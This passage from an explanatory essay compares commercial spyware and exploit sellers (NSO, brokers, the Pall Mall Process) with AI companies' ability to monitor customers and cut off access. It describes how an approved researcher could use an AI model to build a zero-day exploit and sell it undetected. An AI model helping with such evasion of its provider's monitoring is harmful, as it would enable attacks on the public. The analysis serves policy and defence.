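These three cases are among the industry's worst known failures, so they can't show how often sellers' controls succeed. A broker that turned away a suspicious buyer would have little reason to announce it. But in all three cases, the seller had a written policy, and outsiders had to discover that someone had broken it.

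### The Pall Mall Process

Governments are the main customers for these products, so they could use their purchases to influence sellers. In February 2024, Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort to limit irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools without banning them. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025), produced at a conference in Paris in April 2025, is voluntary and non-binding.

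The code covers states as regulators, customers and users of hacking tools. As a customer, for example, a state can refuse to buy from a company that has acted illegally. CyberScoop's *Voluntary ‘Pall Mall Process’ seeks to curb spyware abuses* reported that 21 countries supported the code at first, and Lawfare later counted 25. Belgium had also joined by October 2025.

A ban on purchases could reduce a company's income more than a small fine would, if enough large customers took part. It would also be easier to enforce than a rule about each target, since a government knows which companies it pays. But sellers can look for other customers. *Spyware reform led by France and UK advances* (Martin, 2025) reports that participants feared the market wouldn't cooperate.

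The process has since included a consultation of companies and others, which caused its most public controversy. NSO sent in a submission and then, in its January 2026 report, cited its involvement as a sign of responsible governance. British and French officials replied that they hadn't invited NSO, and that answering a consultation didn't make a company a responsible actor or even a participant in the process. A French official added that a judicial investigation into Pegasus was continuing in France.

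Campaigners want the organisers to exclude companies like NSO until they commit to major reforms. Others want to include companies with bad records, because those companies most need to change. There seems to be no public case yet of a government cancelling a contract because of the code, so there is little evidence that it has changed what sellers or buyers do.

### Are AI companies in a better position?

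A broker normally can't see how an exploit is used after delivering it, but an AI company can usually monitor its customers and cut off their access. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign through its own monitoring, whereas outsiders exposed all three of these sellers. An AI company can also withhold a dangerous answer, which neither a broker nor NSO could do once a customer had the tool.

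NSO is the closest parallel to AI companies because it sold a continuing service. It had an audit log and a kill switch, but it had agreed to let customers keep their operations secret. AI companies face a similar limit when they don't keep a customer's conversations, although filters can still check that customer's requests as they arrive.

Government customers are likely to insist on such secrecy, and they are hard for a seller to discipline. NSO concedes that there are limits to what a private company can require of a sovereign state. Most approved testers are private firms, which have less bargaining power than governments, but Google gives governments priority in its Fairwind programme.

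Cutting off an AI customer also leaves them with any exploit the model has already written, whereas the kill switch can disconnect Pegasus from infected phones.

If the AI company still has a copy of the exploit, it can report the flaw to the software's maker, and a patch would then protect everyone who installs it. A broker would rarely do this because it would destroy its own product. An AI company would mainly have to check the flaw and report it, though it might also face a dispute over the customer's confidential research. This remedy would come too late for anyone the user has already attacked.

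NSO and AI companies both earn money by approving customers, but NSO depended more on each one. Hacking tools were its main business, and each customer it cut off cost it millions of dollars. A security tester brings an AI company far less revenue, and a serious attack could drive away customers who have nothing to do with security. An AI company therefore has less reason than NSO had to ignore misuse by a small firm. It has more reason to ignore misuse by testers at a large organisation that buys AI for thousands of employees, since banning them could endanger a much bigger contract.

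The exploit trade also gives approved AI users a way to profit from breaking their terms. A researcher could use a vetted account to find a zero-day, build a working exploit and sell it to a broker instead of reporting the flaw. At the prices brokers offer, one sale could bring in more than years of salary. Until someone used the exploit, the AI company's records of that researcher would look like its records of anyone who had found a flaw and not yet reported it.
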